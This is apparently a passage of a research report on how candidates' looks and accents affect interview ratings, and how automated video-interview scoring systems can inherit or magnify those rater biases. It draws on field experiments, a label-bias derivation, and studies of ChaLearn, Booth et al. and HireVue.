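Field experiments avoid this problem because the researchers choose the photograph. In Israel, where job seekers can choose whether to attach a photograph, Ruffle and Shtudiner sent 5,312 CVs in pairs to 2,656 advertised jobs between 2008 and 2010. One CV in each pair had a photograph of an attractive or a plain person, and the other was almost identical but had no photograph. The researchers picked the faces from 161 student photographs that eight judges had rated, and left out anyone the judges thought looked less intelligent than average. The table shows how often employers invited each kind of candidate to an interview.

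| | Attractive photograph | No photograph | Plain photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 19.7% | 13.7% | 9.2% |
| Women | 12.8% | 16.6% | 13.6% |

An attractive man had to send about five CVs to get one interview invitation, and a plain man about eleven. Employers can't have favored attractive men only to please customers, because attractive men also got about twice as many invitations as plain men for office jobs (18.3% against 8.6%).

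Attaching a photograph lowered women's callback rate whether they were attractive or plain, and the difference between the two groups could easily be chance. Ruffle and Shtudiner think attractive women did badly mainly because women already at the firm were jealous. They point first to the fact that attractive women did worst, at 9.2%, when the company hired directly instead of through an agency, since the person choosing might then have had to work with them. Plain women and women without a photograph got about 15% from the same companies. But companies placed only a quarter of the advertisements and received roughly 170 CVs with an attractive woman's photograph, so the difference comes to about ten invitations. Employers may also have disapproved of women who attached any photograph. That would explain why photographs hurt plain women too, but not why companies called plain women back about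 as often as women without a photograph.

*The labor market return to an attractive face* (Lopez Boo, Rossi and Urzua, 2013) found that attractive people in Argentina got 36% more responses to their CVs than unattractive people. According to J-PAL's *The Impact of Physical Appearance on Employer Interest in Argentina*, adding a photograph made no difference in itself. Women there gained from good looks when they applied to be secretaries, receptionists or customer-service staff, so the Israeli result for women is not a general rule.

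Like the German telephone calls, these experiments stop before the interview, so they can't show how much of the effect would remain after half an hour of questions. Where applicants send photographs, their looks can count twice, first on the CV and then in the interview.

### Does beauty count against women in jobs seen as male?

The idea that a candidate's looks change the rating goes back to an experiment that Madeline Heilman and Lois Saruwatari published in 1979. As Ruffle and Shtudiner describe it, 45 students assessed job applications with photographs. Good looks helped men applying for either managerial or clerical jobs. They also helped women applying for clerical jobs, but attractive women got lower ratings than unattractive women for managerial jobs. Psychologists call this the "beauty is beastly" effect. The usual explanation is that beauty makes a woman seem more feminine, and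 so less suited to work that people think of as masculine.

Larger collections of evidence don't support the claim that the effect of looks depends on a candidate's sex. Hosoda and colleagues found that attractiveness mattered as much for men as for women. Courtright and colleagues tested the claim directly for leadership and found that looks helped both sexes equally. The bias was as strong for executive roles as for others.

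The interviews in Taiwan support a milder version. Tsai and colleagues asked each interviewer how masculine or feminine the job was, and found that good looks still helped candidates whose sex didn't match the job, but helped them less. This was true for both men seeking jobs seen as feminine and women seeking jobs seen as masculine. So an attractive woman applying for an engineering job might gain less from her looks than an attractive man would, but still be no worse off than a plain woman.

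### Are good-looking people better at the job?

*Beauty and Professional Success* (Bortnikova, Havranek and Irsova, 2024), a meta-analysis of 1,159 estimates from 67 studies, found that people who were a standard deviation better-looking earned or produced 4.3% more on average. This is the best evidence an employer could cite to defend the preference for better-looking candidates as a fair guide to ability, but correcting for publication bias reduced the difference to 2.9% or less. After a further adjustment for cognitive ability, almost nothing remained, except among sex workers.

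Looks were also linked to productivity about as strongly as to earnings. If employers paid attractive people more simply because they liked having them around, looks should be linked more strongly to earnings than to productivity. Bortnikova and colleagues therefore think attractive people earn more mostly because beauty goes with useful qualities, especially intelligence.

That is a reasonable reading of the pay data, but a weaker excuse for interviewers. Some of the productivity measures, such as sales and study results, may depend on how customers and teachers respond to a face. Bortnikova and colleagues acknowledge that direct evidence of a link between beauty and intelligence is inconclusive. Stephen Courtright says in *‘Beauty bias’ strongly shapes who we view as leaders* (Lawson, 2025) that good looks have no effect on how well leaders lead.

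The argument also can't show that raters were right in the experiments Hosoda and colleagues pooled, where attractive and unattractive candidates had the same qualifications. At most, those raters were using the face to guess at abilities the file didn't mention. An average earnings difference of 3% or 4% is weak evidence for such a guess, especially for an interviewer who can ask the candidate questions.

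Sales and service jobs might be an exception, since customers could prefer to buy from attractive staff. *The ‘beauty bias’ in the service industry is inconsistent and sometimes backfires* (Petrova, 2025) reports on a meta-analysis by Goldar Lenjeu Chefor and Ellis Chefor of 54 articles with more than 41,000 participants. Customers rated attractive staff more highly on average, but the effect varied so much that a new study could find anything from a slight disadvantage to a moderate advantage. When the service went wrong, customers could judge attractive staff more harshly than others, perhaps because they had expected more of them.

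These were customers' opinions of people already doing the job, so most of the results provide little evidence about interviewers. But looks had no significant effect on sales performance, so even an employer who counted customers' tastes as part of the job would have trouble using these results to justify higher interview marks for attractive salespeople.

### Looks, confidence and voice

Mobius and Rosenblat (2006), in *Why Beauty Matters*, separated looks from skill by choosing a task in which looks don't help. They recruited 330 students in Tucumán, Argentina, half to act as employers and half as workers, who had 15 minutes to solve as many computer mazes as they could. Fifty high-school students rated everyone's looks from photographs. The better-looking workers solved no more mazes than the others, but they expected to do better. Workers rated one standard deviation better-looking predicted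 scores about 13% higher, even after the researchers controlled for practice times and actual scores.

Five employers assessed each worker. They all saw the same CV, which included the worker's time on a practice maze, but they differed in what else they saw or heard. Telephone calls and meetings lasted up to five minutes, and the employers could ask anything. Each employer then estimated how many mazes the worker would solve, and lost money for each maze the estimate was off by. The experimenters generally used these estimates to pay the workers, so the estimates served as wages. The table shows how much higher the wage was for a worker who was one standard deviation better-looking.

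| What the employer had besides the CV | Rise in wage |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2% (could be chance) |
| Photograph | 13% |
| Telephone call | 13% |
| Photograph and telephone call | 12% |
| Photograph and meeting | 17% |

Employers who spoke to the workers only by telephone overrated the attractive ones about as much as employers who saw only a photograph, so something about the way attractive people talked must have impressed them. Confident workers got higher estimates over the telephone, but confidence accounts for less than 3 of the 13 percentage points. Mobius and Rosenblat attribute most of the rest to communication and social skills, which good-looking people may have developed because teachers and others treated them better as they grew up.

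Mobius and Rosenblat attribute 15–20% of attractive workers' advantage over the whole experiment to confidence, about 40% to employers' stereotypes about faces, and about 40% to the impression workers make when they speak. These shares are rough because the effects overlap. Employers who both saw a photograph and heard the worker were no more impressed by attractive workers than employers who did only one.

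The employers apparently expected attractive workers to solve more mazes, rather than wanting to do them a favour. They were told beforehand which estimates would affect a worker's pay, and they were no more generous to attractive workers on those estimates than on the others. As in Taveras and colleagues' accent experiment, though, personal liking had little chance to affect the results.

The telephone result means that hiding a candidate's face may not remove the advantage of good looks. It is less clear whether all of that advantage should be removed. Speaking well is part of the job in telephone support, though not in solving mazes, so a candidate who really does explain things more clearly deserves a higher mark for a support job, however she acquired the skill. The experiment also had only 165 workers, all students in one city, which is too few to estimate the shares in a real interview.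 A structured interview would give employers better evidence than five minutes of free conversation.

### What changes on video

Looks may matter a little less on video than in person. Petrova reports that service workers' looks had a weaker effect in virtual encounters than in face-to-face ones. In the maze experiment, the advantage of good looks was also smaller with a photograph and a telephone call than with a meeting, although that difference could be due to chance. The camera may be part of the reason, because a view of only the head and shoulders hides most of the body. The Chefors found that body shape was linked even more strongly than the face to whether customers found someone attractive.

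Weight can still show on video. In 1994 Regina Pingitore and colleagues published an experiment in which actors recorded mock job interviews at their normal weight and in padding that made them look overweight. Raters were less willing to hire candidates who looked overweight, particularly women. The design is close to a matched-guise experiment, since the same actors played both versions.

A visible mark on a candidate's face can affect what an interviewer takes in and how much they like the candidate. In an experiment published in 2012, Juan Madera and Michelle Hebl tracked people's eyes as they watched a recorded interview. When the candidate had a scar or birthmark on the cheek, viewers looked at the cheek more, remembered less of what the candidate had said and gave lower ratings. Managers who interviewed people face to face showed a similar pattern. A recording that fills the screen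 with the candidate's face could make such a mark harder to ignore, although it also lets the rater replay an answer.

Backgrounds affect first impressions too. Abi Cook, Meg Thompson and Paddy Ross (2023) had people rate faces in pictures made to look like video calls. The faces seemed more trustworthy and competent in front of a bookcase or houseplants than in front of a living room or a novelty picture. The raters had no answers to judge, so the effect on an interview rating is probably smaller. Bookshelves have also changed the scores given by some scoring software. A background is easier to change than a face, but a candidate who has to record in a shared bedroom has less choice than one with a home office.

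Lighting and camera angle can change how attractive a candidate's face appears. Tsai and colleagues note that some people are more photogenic than others and might get higher ratings from someone watching a recording than from the interviewer in the room. Poor light or a cheap webcam could also make a good-looking candidate look plain. A rater who sees only the recording can't correct for these effects.

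## How can interviewers' preferences get into an automated score?

Software can lower a candidate's score for an accent, or raise it for good looks, even if nobody labels candidates by accent or looks. Bias can enter the score in four ways: through errors in the transcript, features that reveal accent or looks, the human ratings a model is trained on, and associations that a general-purpose model already has. It can also enter after scoring, when a recruiter reads the score alongside the video.

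### One answer, from microphone to score

Suppose Ana, who grew up speaking Spanish, records an answer about calming an angry customer. If speech recognition transcribes "calmed" as "called", the transcript contains a weaker answer than the one she gave, and any later step that uses the text will repeat the mistake. Speech recognition makes more errors with some accents than with others, so it can hurt the same candidates interviewers mark down, even though interviewers didn't cause this bias.

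Software then measures the recording's features. None of them is labelled "accent", but some are proxies, meaning they carry information about something nobody gave the model. *CommonAccent* (Zuluaga-Gomez, Ahmed and colleagues, 2023) describes software that classified English accents from speech with up to 95% accuracy. Text can also reveal a speaker's background. *Native Language Identification with Large Language Models* (Zhang and Salle, 2023) reports that GPT-4 could identify a writer's first language from a text in English 91.7% of the time. Some of its clues were spelling errors, which a transcript of Ana's speech wouldn't contain, but others were sentence patterns and phrases translated directly from the first language, which the transcript might contain.

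Next, a scoring model turns the features into a score. If it learned from interviewers' ratings, it may have picked up their preferences. This problem is older than video interviews. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) describes a medical school that built a program to sort applications, using files from years when people had chosen the students. The program discriminated against women and people with an immigrant background, apparently because the selectors had.

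A general-purpose model doesn't need interviewers' ratings to score interviews, but it picks up associations from its own training. These may help explain why Indian transcripts got lower scores in the study by Rao and colleagues. But when *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) tested language models on interview answers with markers of an accent, about half showed no significant bias. Models that process audio can also react to the voice itself. In *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026), speech models gave their least helpful advice to speakers with Eastern European accents.

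### How much of the raters' bias a model inherits

For a model trained on ratings, a little algebra shows how much bias to expect. Write each rating as

Y = M + bA

where M is the merit of the answers, A is 1 for a candidate with a non-standard accent and 0 for anyone else, and b is the accent penalty. Measure everything in standard deviations of the ratings within each group, and set b = −0.46, the average penalty that Maindidze and colleagues found. Assume that merit is equal across the two groups, so that any gap in their average ratings is bias.

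The model gets neither M nor A, only the features X. If it predicts the average rating of people with the same features, its score is

E[Y | X] = E[M | X] + b × P(A = 1 | X).

The first term is the best estimate of merit from the features. If the cues to accent are unrelated to merit, this estimate is the same on average for both groups. The second term is the penalty, b, multiplied by the probability that the candidate has an accent, given the features. The average gap in scores is therefore b times the difference between the two groups' average probabilities.

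That difference equals R², the share of the variation in accent that the features capture. (If p is the probability, the difference in average p between the groups is Cov(p, A)/Var(A). Because p is the best prediction of A, Cov(p, A) equals Var(p), so the difference is Var(p)/Var(A), which is R².) So the model inherits a gap of b × R².

Suppose half the candidates have an accent and R² is 0.5. The probability of having an accent, as predicted from the features, then averages 0.75 for accented candidates and 0.25 for everyone else. These averages differ by 0.5, so the gap is 0.46 × 0.5 = 0.23. If the features contained no information about accent, the gap would be zero. If they could be used to classify candidates with 95% accuracy, with equal error rates in both groups, R² would be at least 0.81 and the gap at least 0.37.

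Islev, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, proved a more general version of this result and tested it on 1,112 applications to a master's programme. They treated the admissions officers' scores, which ran from 4 to 20, as correct, then raised the men's scores and lowered the women's. The model they trained on these altered scores had no field for gender, but the application texts revealed it almost perfectly, so the model inherited nearly all of the added bias, in an amount that closely matched the formula. When men gained 2.5 points on average and women lost 2.5, almost no women reached the top 20%. Because the researchers added the bias themselves, the test confirms the mechanism but doesn't show how biased real ratings are.

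Islev and colleagues also found a gender gap that biased ratings probably didn't cause. When they trained the model on the original scores, it gave an application 0.67 points more with a woman's name and pronouns than with a man's. They suggest that the model's summary of the texts missed some qualities that the officers valued and that were more common among women, so the model used gender as a proxy for them. The gap almost disappeared with fuller information about the applicants. An automated interview scorer could similarly favor or penalize an accent if its features missed something relevant to the job. A gap in automated scores therefore doesn't prove that the raters were biased.

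### Why the gap can grow

The 0.23 gap is measured on the scale of the original ratings. But an employer who passes the top fifth of candidates uses only their order, so the gap's effect depends on how large it is relative to the spread of the scores.

Automated scores usually vary less than interviewers' ratings, because a model predicts a score near the average when its features carry little information about the quality of an answer. Suppose the features capture accent fully but only half the variance in merit. The model then reproduces the whole 0.46 penalty, but the standard deviation within each group falls to √0.5, or about 0.71, times that of the ratings. The standardised gap is therefore 0.46 / 0.71 = 0.65, which is larger than the gap in the interviewers' ratings.

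If the features capture a share q of the variation in merit, the standardised gap is roughly 0.46 × R² / √q. The table applies this formula to an employer that passes 20% of candidates with a standard accent.

| Accent captured (R²) | Merit captured (q) | Standardised gap | Accented candidates who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviewers' own ratings | | 0.46 | 10% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.32 | 12% |
| 50% | 20% | 0.50 | 9% |
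| 100% | 50% | 0.65 | 7% |
| 100% | 20% | 1.03 | 3% |

The rows with 20% are plausible. Booth, Hickman and colleagues (2021), in *Bias and Fairness in Multimodal Machine Learning*, trained models on mock interviews with 733 people. The best model's scores had a correlation of 0.46 with the human ratings, so they captured about a fifth of the variation in those ratings. Real ratings also contain random error that no feature can predict, and this narrows the spread of a model's scores in the same way.

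### Three false reassurances

Deleting any column for accent or attractiveness from the data doesn't necessarily keep interviewers' preferences out of the score. The model in the derivation never had an accent column, and it picked up the gap from the other features. Gender wasn't a feature in the 733 interviews either, but Booth and colleagues could still recover it from the voice almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.99. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random woman as more likely to be female than a random man, so 0.5 is guessing.) The AUC was 0.79 from the face and body movements and 0.73 from the words. Removing the obvious clues may not be enough either. After Islev and colleagues took names, pronouns and similar cues out of the applications, a model could still predict gender with an AUC of 0.81.

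Attractiveness is probably harder for software to infer than gender, but a system that analyzes the image can use the candidate's face. Even a voice-only system might pick up some of the bias, since employers in Mobius and Rosenblat's maze experiment overrated good-looking workers they had spoken to only by telephone.

Averaging marks from several raters reduces the effect of what is peculiar to each rater, such as tiredness or a dislike of long answers, but it doesn't remove the preferences they share. If five raters take 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8 off an accented candidate's mark, their average still includes a penalty of 0.46. Averaging can even make a shared preference easier for a model to learn, because the averaged marks contain less random error.

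High agreement, whether among raters or between raters and the model, is not evidence of fairness. Two raters who both take half a point off every accented candidate agree perfectly about the penalty. If half the candidates have an accent, a score that measured merit exactly and ignored accent would correlate at 0.97 with the biased ratings above, while a score that copied the bias exactly would correlate at 1. A developer who chose between them by their agreement with the raters would choose the biased score, and would see little difference between the two.

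Leong, Roohr and colleagues (2019), in *To Trust, or Not to Trust?*, looked for shared preferences in the ratings of 1,887 recorded answers. The same five people rated every answer, and their agreement was good (0.79, where 1 is perfect). Two other people noted each candidate's looks, accent, weight, age, race and gender, any facial mark, and the room behind them. A model given only these details predicted which answers had above-average ratings. Its above-average predictions were right 74% of the time, compared with 51% for guessing.

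That result probably overstates the raters' bias. Each candidate answered up to eight questions, and the researchers put some of a person's answers in the training data and others in the test data. Such a detailed description can come close to identifying one person, so the model may partly have learned who the good candidates were. A simpler model, which adds up the effect of each detail and is worse at recognising individuals, was right only 58% of the time. Some of the details may also correlate with real differences in skill.

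Adding more accented speakers to the training data won't remove the gap either if the same raters mark them down. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, deliberately introduced different faults into seven datasets, including income, credit and medical image data. Leaving out members of the disadvantaged group did less harm than researchers commonly assume, while biased labels combined with strong proxies for group membership did much more.

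### The interview as a noisy channel

A second paper, *Integrating Psychometrics and Computing Perspectives on Bias and Fairness in Affective Computing* (Booth, Hickman and colleagues, 2021), offers a way to search a whole scoring system for places where bias could enter. It borrows a model from communication theory, in which a sender puts an idea into a message, the message travels through a channel that may distort it, and a receiver interprets it. Ana, for example, has an idea of how she handled the customer and puts it into words and gestures. Her webcam and internet connection carry them to a rater, who forms an impression of her skill. Errors can come from how Ana expresses herself, what the connection does to the recording, or how the rater interprets it.

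In an automated interview system, human raters score candidates' behaviour, and their scores become the training labels. Software also measures features of that behaviour and passes them to the model. People then use the model's predictions to judge whether the system is good enough, and they may change it and repeat the process.

At each link, Booth and colleagues look for two kinds of error. Contamination occurs when irrelevant information gets in, such as when an accent affects a mark for problem-solving. Deficiency occurs when relevant information is lost, such as when speech recognition drops the sentence in which Ana explains what she did. Either error is a bias if it affects one group more than another. A microphone that makes everyone equally hard to understand reduces accuracy without causing bias, but bad internet connections can cause bias because poorer candidates are more likely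 to have them.

The researchers demonstrated their approach on mock interviews with 511 college students, who each answered six questions. At least three trained raters rated each student on hireability, perceived intelligence and five personality traits, and the researchers averaged the ratings. They then trained models on nearly 7,900 features of the words, voice and picture. They compared men with women and did not test accents.

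The raters scored women as slightly more hireable than men (d = 0.11), and the gap was larger in the model's predictions (d = 0.37). If an employer had selected the top 10% by the raters' marks, men and women would have passed at the same rate. With the model's predictions, 11% of women and 8% of men would have passed. That adverse impact ratio of 0.7 is below the usual warning line of 0.8, but the study had fewer than 200 men, so the change comes to only about four people.

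The growth in the gap is more convincing because it happened for all seven qualities. For extraversion, the gap grew from 0.09 to 0.49. Booth and colleagues think this may be partly because the model's predictions had a narrower spread, from about 3 to 6, than the raters' marks, which ran from 1 to 7. But halving the spread would only raise a hireability gap of 0.11 to 0.22, so the model may also have used features correlated with gender, or chance may have contributed.

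Booth and colleagues argue that a model that no longer changes after training can't be a source of bias, so the bias must come from an earlier step. This is useful advice about where to look, but the scores can still be more biased than the ratings, because a model can enlarge an existing gap, as the arithmetic above shows.

### When a recruiter sees the score

Many employers leave the decision to a person, but the evidence is mixed on whether people notice unfair scores. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), people screened CVs for 16 occupations, with or without simulated AI recommendations that favoured candidates of one race. They had four minutes to choose three of five candidates, according to TechRepublic's *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says*. Participants chose white and non-white candidates equally often without recommendations, but followed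 biased recommendations up to 90% of the time. A recruiter with Ana's video has more information than a CV provides, but may not watch it closely if there are hundreds of others.

A faulty transcript can also influence the recruiter directly if it appears as subtitles. Kadoma, Shrivastava and Naaman (*Lost in Transcription*, 2026) showed 207 people in the United States one-minute clips of talks by South Asian men, using AI to give each speaker an Indian or an American accent. Some clips had accurate subtitles. Others had subtitles with real errors from Google Meet, which got roughly three words in ten wrong, the highest error rate of the services they tried. The faulty subtitles lowered the speaker's rating by 0.45 points on a five-point scale and the content's rating by 0.34, although viewers could hear what he was saying.

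The loss was about the same for both accents, so the subtitles disadvantage accented speakers only if the software makes more errors with their speech. The accent itself made no difference to the ratings, perhaps because the AI voices didn't sound fully American.

A score can also make recruiters fairer. In field experiments, the economist Mallory Avery and colleagues found that showing evaluators the applicants' AI scores closed a gender gap that had disadvantaged women. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) compared lists of candidates on a real recruitment platform. Recruiters who searched by hand produced lists fairer to both sexes than the AI's, but the fairest lists came from recruiters who looked at the AI's suggestions first and then searched for more candidates themselves. Both studies examined gender, not accents. They suggest that recruiters help most when they keep looking beyond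 the software's suggestions.

A recruiter's decision may also affect later candidates. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) points out that decisions people make with AI's help become training data for the next system. If recruiters follow a biased score, their choices will look like independent human agreement with it.

### When automation would lower the bias

By the formula above, a model's standardised gap is smaller than the interviewers' when R² is less than √q. If the features capture half the variation in merit, the model's gap is smaller as long as the features capture less than 71% of the variation in accent. A system that scores only the words of an accurate transcript has a good chance of meeting this condition, because the transcript leaves out most of the accent. A system that also scores the voice for a small gain in accuracy could easily fail to meet it.

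Automation would also help if the raters who supplied the training labels were less biased than the interviewers it replaces. If the labels carried a penalty of 0.2, a model that captured accent fully but only half the variation in merit would still have a gap of 0.28, below 0.46.

A model trained on job performance instead of interview ratings might even reverse the bias. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (Rambachan and Roth, 2019) shows how. Suppose a manager dislikes accents and hires accented candidates only when something unrecorded in the interview strikes him as exceptional. The accented people he hires will tend to do better than other employees with the same recorded features. A model trained on employees' performance will associate an accent with good work and give accented candidates higher scores. The more biased the manager was, the higher those scores will be.

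This is a mathematical result, which Rambachan and Roth illustrated with simulations based on police searches in New York, not with hiring data. It holds only if the developers train the model solely on people the manager hired. If they count everyone he rejected as a failure, or train the model to predict whom he would hire, the model inherits his bias. The features must also reveal who has an accent, or the effect may go the other way.

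The measure of performance also has to be fair, which is difficult when it is a supervisor's opinion. A supervisor who shares the manager's dislike of accents will put the penalty back into the labels. Counts of errors or completed tasks are safer, though few jobs can be measured by those alone.

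## Have systems trained on interviewers' ratings picked up voice and looks?

Models trained on human ratings have reproduced raters' preferences about age and sex, and the people who rated one widely used training set favoured attractive people. It is much less clear whether such models have learned the accent penalty, because researchers have mostly compared sexes, ethnic groups or age groups, and hardly ever accents. The systems they tested all date from before 2025, and employers can now give a transcript or recording to a general-purpose model that was never trained on interview ratings. The results are therefore partly out of date, but they are the most direct evidence on whether software learns interviewers' preferences.

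### Turning a recording into numbers

The 733 mock interviews that Booth and colleagues collected show how these systems usually work. Participants, mostly students, spent one to three minutes answering each of six questions for a generic team-leader job. At least three trained research assistants rated each interview on whether they would recommend hiring the person and whether they expected the person to do the job well.

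Software then took about 6,000 measurements of each participant. Most came from the transcript, including how often someone used a particular word or phrase. Another 125 described the voice, including its loudness and small irregularities in its pitch. The other 250 described the video image, including movements of individual facial muscles, how much the person moved, and how large the face appeared on screen. A random forest, a method that averages the predictions of hundreds of decision trees, learned which combinations of measurements went with high ratings. The researchers always tested it on people it had not been trained on.

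### Fifteen seconds on YouTube

The best-known public data set for this kind of work, First Impressions, consists of YouTube clips rather than interviews. ChaLearn, a non-profit that organises machine-learning competitions, used it in 2017 to challenge teams to predict whether people would invite a stranger to a job interview. Escalante, Kaya and colleagues describe the competition in *Modeling, Recognizing, and Explaining Apparent Personality from Videos* (2020). The data set has 10,000 clips, about 15 seconds long on average, from more than 3,000 videos of people talking to a camera in English. Some 2,500 online workers compared the clips in pairs, choosing which person seemed friendlier, better organised and so on, and which one they would rather invite to an interview. A statistical model turned these choices into a score from 0 to 1 for each clip, much as chess ratings are calculated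 from wins and losses.

The workers had no job in mind and heard no interview answers, so they had little to judge except the impression each person made. Their impressions of five personality traits accounted for 91% of the variation in the interview scores. The scores are therefore a poor substitute for those from a structured interview, but they are useful for studying what first impressions depend on.

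Escalante and colleagues counted a clip as an invitation if its interview score was above average. Women's clips earned invitations 56% of the time and men's just under 50%. The rate was 56% for Asian people, 54% for White people and 44% for Black people. Sex and ethnicity each explained less than 1% of the variation in scores, but small average differences can still matter when an employer picks only the top few candidates. The speakers also said different things, so these gaps are weaker evidence of bias than gaps from a matched-guise experiment.

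In *Person Perception Biases Exposed*, Jacques Junior, Palmero and colleagues (2020) went back to the workers' original choices and found that the gaps often grew when those choices became scores. The table shows how often the first person in each kind of pair came out ahead on the interview question.

| Pair | Workers chose the first person | First person had the higher score |
|---|---|---|
| Woman and man | 51.8% | 53.6% |
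| White person and Black person | 53.0% | 56.8% |
| White woman and Black woman | 54.4% | 60.5% |
| White man and Black man | 51.2% | 51.3% |

Jacques Junior and colleagues say that converting choices between clips into scores magnified the bias, but the gaps would grow even if the conversion added no bias of its own. A single choice between two clips depends a lot on chance, while a score combines many choices, so a weak but consistent preference shows up more clearly in the scores. Whatever the cause, a model trains on the scores, where the preference is easier to learn.

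The workers also tended to prefer the more attractive of two people, and the preference grew with the difference in attractiveness. Jacques Junior and colleagues measured attractiveness with software trained on photographs that 60 young volunteers had rated from 1 to 5. They compared only White people of the same sex, to keep ethnicity and sex from affecting the result. The preference was stronger when workers compared two women than when they compared two men. Cameras and lighting may partly explain the preference, since a flattering picture could raise both the software's rating and the workers' opinion.

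### What the winning model learned

The competition's winning entry used the face, the voice and the "scene", its developers' term for the whole first frame of the clip, including the background. It could also print reasons for its recommendations. In one example, it recommended rejecting a woman because its ratings of her agreeableness and extroversion were too low, and the printed explanation attributed those ratings mainly to her face.

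Escalante and colleagues compared this model's predictions with the workers' scores by age and sex. Among people of working age, the workers had invited men more often the older they looked. They had invited women most often at 19 to 24, and less often after that. The model closely reproduced the pattern for men, but its peak for women was at 25 to 32. Nobody programmed the model to favor older men and younger women, so it must have learned this from the workers' scores.

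The researchers did not make the same comparison for attractiveness. The model probably picked up the raters' preference for attractive people, because an entry that looked only at faces was nearly as accurate as the winner (0.916 against 0.921). However, 84% of the test clips came from videos that had also supplied training clips, so the models could do well partly by recognising people, as in the study by Leong and colleagues.

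Jacques Junior and colleagues describe a study in which Shen Yan, Di Huang and Mohammad Soleymani trained models on the same clips. The pattern of bias depended on whether a model used sound, pictures or words, and combining them introduced more bias.

The organisers warned against using such models to screen applicants. They wanted software that could analyse a candidate's face and explain why a biased interviewer had rejected them. Some in the industry saw other uses. Lindsey Zuloaga, then director of data science at the interview company HireVue, wrote in *The Impact of First Impressions on Hiring* that her team was "excited by the potential" of the data. Her comment shows interest but doesn't establish that HireVue built a product on the data.

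### Words, voice or face?

Faces and voices predicted the ChaLearn scores better than words did, and adding a transcript to a model that already had sound and pictures made almost no difference. In Booth and colleagues' mock interviews, however, words predicted the ratings best. This is probably because the YouTubers in the ChaLearn videos, unlike the mock interview participants, weren't answering questions, so their raters had little content to judge and had to rely on something else.

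Booth and colleagues selected 262 men and 262 women whose average ratings were almost equal. If an employer had taken the top 10% by the human ratings, men and women would have passed at the same rate. The researchers then trained separate models on words, voice and face, and one on all three, to see what each type of data added. The table gives averages over 100 repetitions.

| What the model used | Correlation with human ratings | Correlation for women minus correlation for men | Adverse impact ratio, top 10% |
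|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 0.45 | 0.04 | 0.87 |
| Voice | 0.35 | 0.07 | 0.87 |
| Face and movement | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.52 |
| All three | 0.46 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

Adding voice and face to the words raised the correlation by only 0.01 but lowered the adverse impact ratio from 0.87 to 0.76, below the usual 0.8 warning line, so an employer would have gained almost nothing for the extra risk. However, the top 10% is only 52 people, and moving about two of them from one sex to the other would account for the whole drop. The result for the face is more convincing, because a ratio of 0.52 means a split of roughly 34 to 18, which is hard to attribute to chance.

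A difference in average ratings can't explain this gap in the face model's predictions, because women's and men's average ratings were almost the same. The gap may have arisen because the model predicted women's ratings more accurately than men's. More informative predictions spread further from the average, which would put more women at the very top and the very bottom. In an earlier study that Booth and colleagues cite, a model that used several types of data was more accurate for men, so models aren't always more accurate for women.

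These results are about gender. Booth and colleagues didn't measure anyone's accent or looks, and the modest sex gap in the voice model is weak evidence of how it would treat a Spanish or Indian accent. But gender could be predicted almost perfectly from the voice features, so we can't assume that those features contained no information about accent.

### Whose ratings?

Aspiring Minds, an assessment company that SHL bought in 2020, recruited people with experience in human resources or training in psychology to rate candidates' answers, which gave it the labels for Autoview, its video-interview product. The company removed raters who agreed too little with the others. This is a sensible way to catch careless work, but it can also remove a rater who doesn't share the others' preferences.

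In a Brookings Institution working paper, *Determining systematic differences in human graders for machine learning-based automated hiring*, Teodorescu, Ordabayeva and colleagues (2022) tested how much raters' own characteristics affect their marks. The raters were 926 online workers in the United States and 1,133 people with human resources experience in India. Each assessed three interviews, chosen at random from 100 Aspiring Minds interviews, as text, sound or video. The raters also answered questionnaires about their attitudes and ways of thinking.

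In both countries, graders who trusted their feelings more or thought their own culture superior said they were more likely to hire the candidates. Other traits mattered in only one country. Graders who scored higher on patriotism gave lower marks in the US, and graders who supported women's rights gave lower marks in India. The paper contradicts itself on numeracy, reporting in one place that more numerate Americans gave higher marks and in another that they gave lower marks.

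This is good evidence that raters' characteristics affect their marks, but weaker evidence about the effect of their country, because the two groups also differed in occupation and in how the researchers recruited them. Only 317 of the Indian graders passed the attention checks, although Teodorescu and colleagues report that excluding those who failed didn't change the results.

A grader who is strict with everyone also doesn't disadvantage any group, so long as graders and candidates are matched at random. Bias requires graders to treat some candidates differently from others. The closest result to this is that the link between a grader's cultural elitism and the marks depended strongly on the candidate's sex in India but not in the United States. The graders also rated the strength of each candidate's accent, so the researchers could have tested the accent penalty, but their analysis concentrated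 on the graders' own traits. The researchers also didn't train separate models on American and Indian marks, which would have shown directly how the choice of raters changes the scores.

Teodorescu and colleagues conclude that the software corrected several human biases, but the result they rely on would appear even if the software were badly biased against women or people with accents. They subtracted each grader's mark from the software's score and found that the effects of the graders' traits had reversed. This had to happen because the software gives a candidate the same score whoever the grader is. If trusting graders give 0.3 points more, the software's score minus theirs is automatically 0.3 points lower. Two of the five authors worked for the vendor.

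### HireVue stops scoring faces

HireVue was the best-known company to score candidates' faces as well as their words and voices. In January 2021, after complaints from privacy campaigners, it announced that it had dropped facial analysis. It said the face added little to the predictions of its improved language software. The weak result for the face in Booth and colleagues' study, published later that year, fits that explanation.

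The models in the company's later validation study leave out tone of voice too. In *Psychometric Properties of Automated Video Interview Competency Assessments*, Liff, Mondragon and colleagues describe 15 models, each scoring a skill such as problem solving or adaptability from the transcript alone. They cite Booth and colleagues' finding about group differences as one reason for using only words. Four of the five authors worked at HireVue, so the company was largely evaluating its own product.

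The training data came from real applicants in the United States. Thirty raters watched the videos, at least two per answer, and marked each answer on a scale with written examples of weak and strong behaviour. They received several hours of training, including practice on sample answers and warnings about common biases. This rating process was much closer to a structured interview than the ChaLearn comparisons were. The software then learned to predict the average mark from the words, and was penalised during training for producing differences between demographic groups.

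The models' scores correlated 0.66 on average with the human marks. Across five groups totalling 1,124 workers, the average correlation between the scores and job performance was 0.24. Liff and colleagues compare this with 0.32 for interviews scored by people, which is lower than the 0.42 usually quoted for structured interviews because it leaves out statistical corrections. On this evidence, the software predicts performance a little less well than human interviewers do, though the two figures come from different jobs and candidates.

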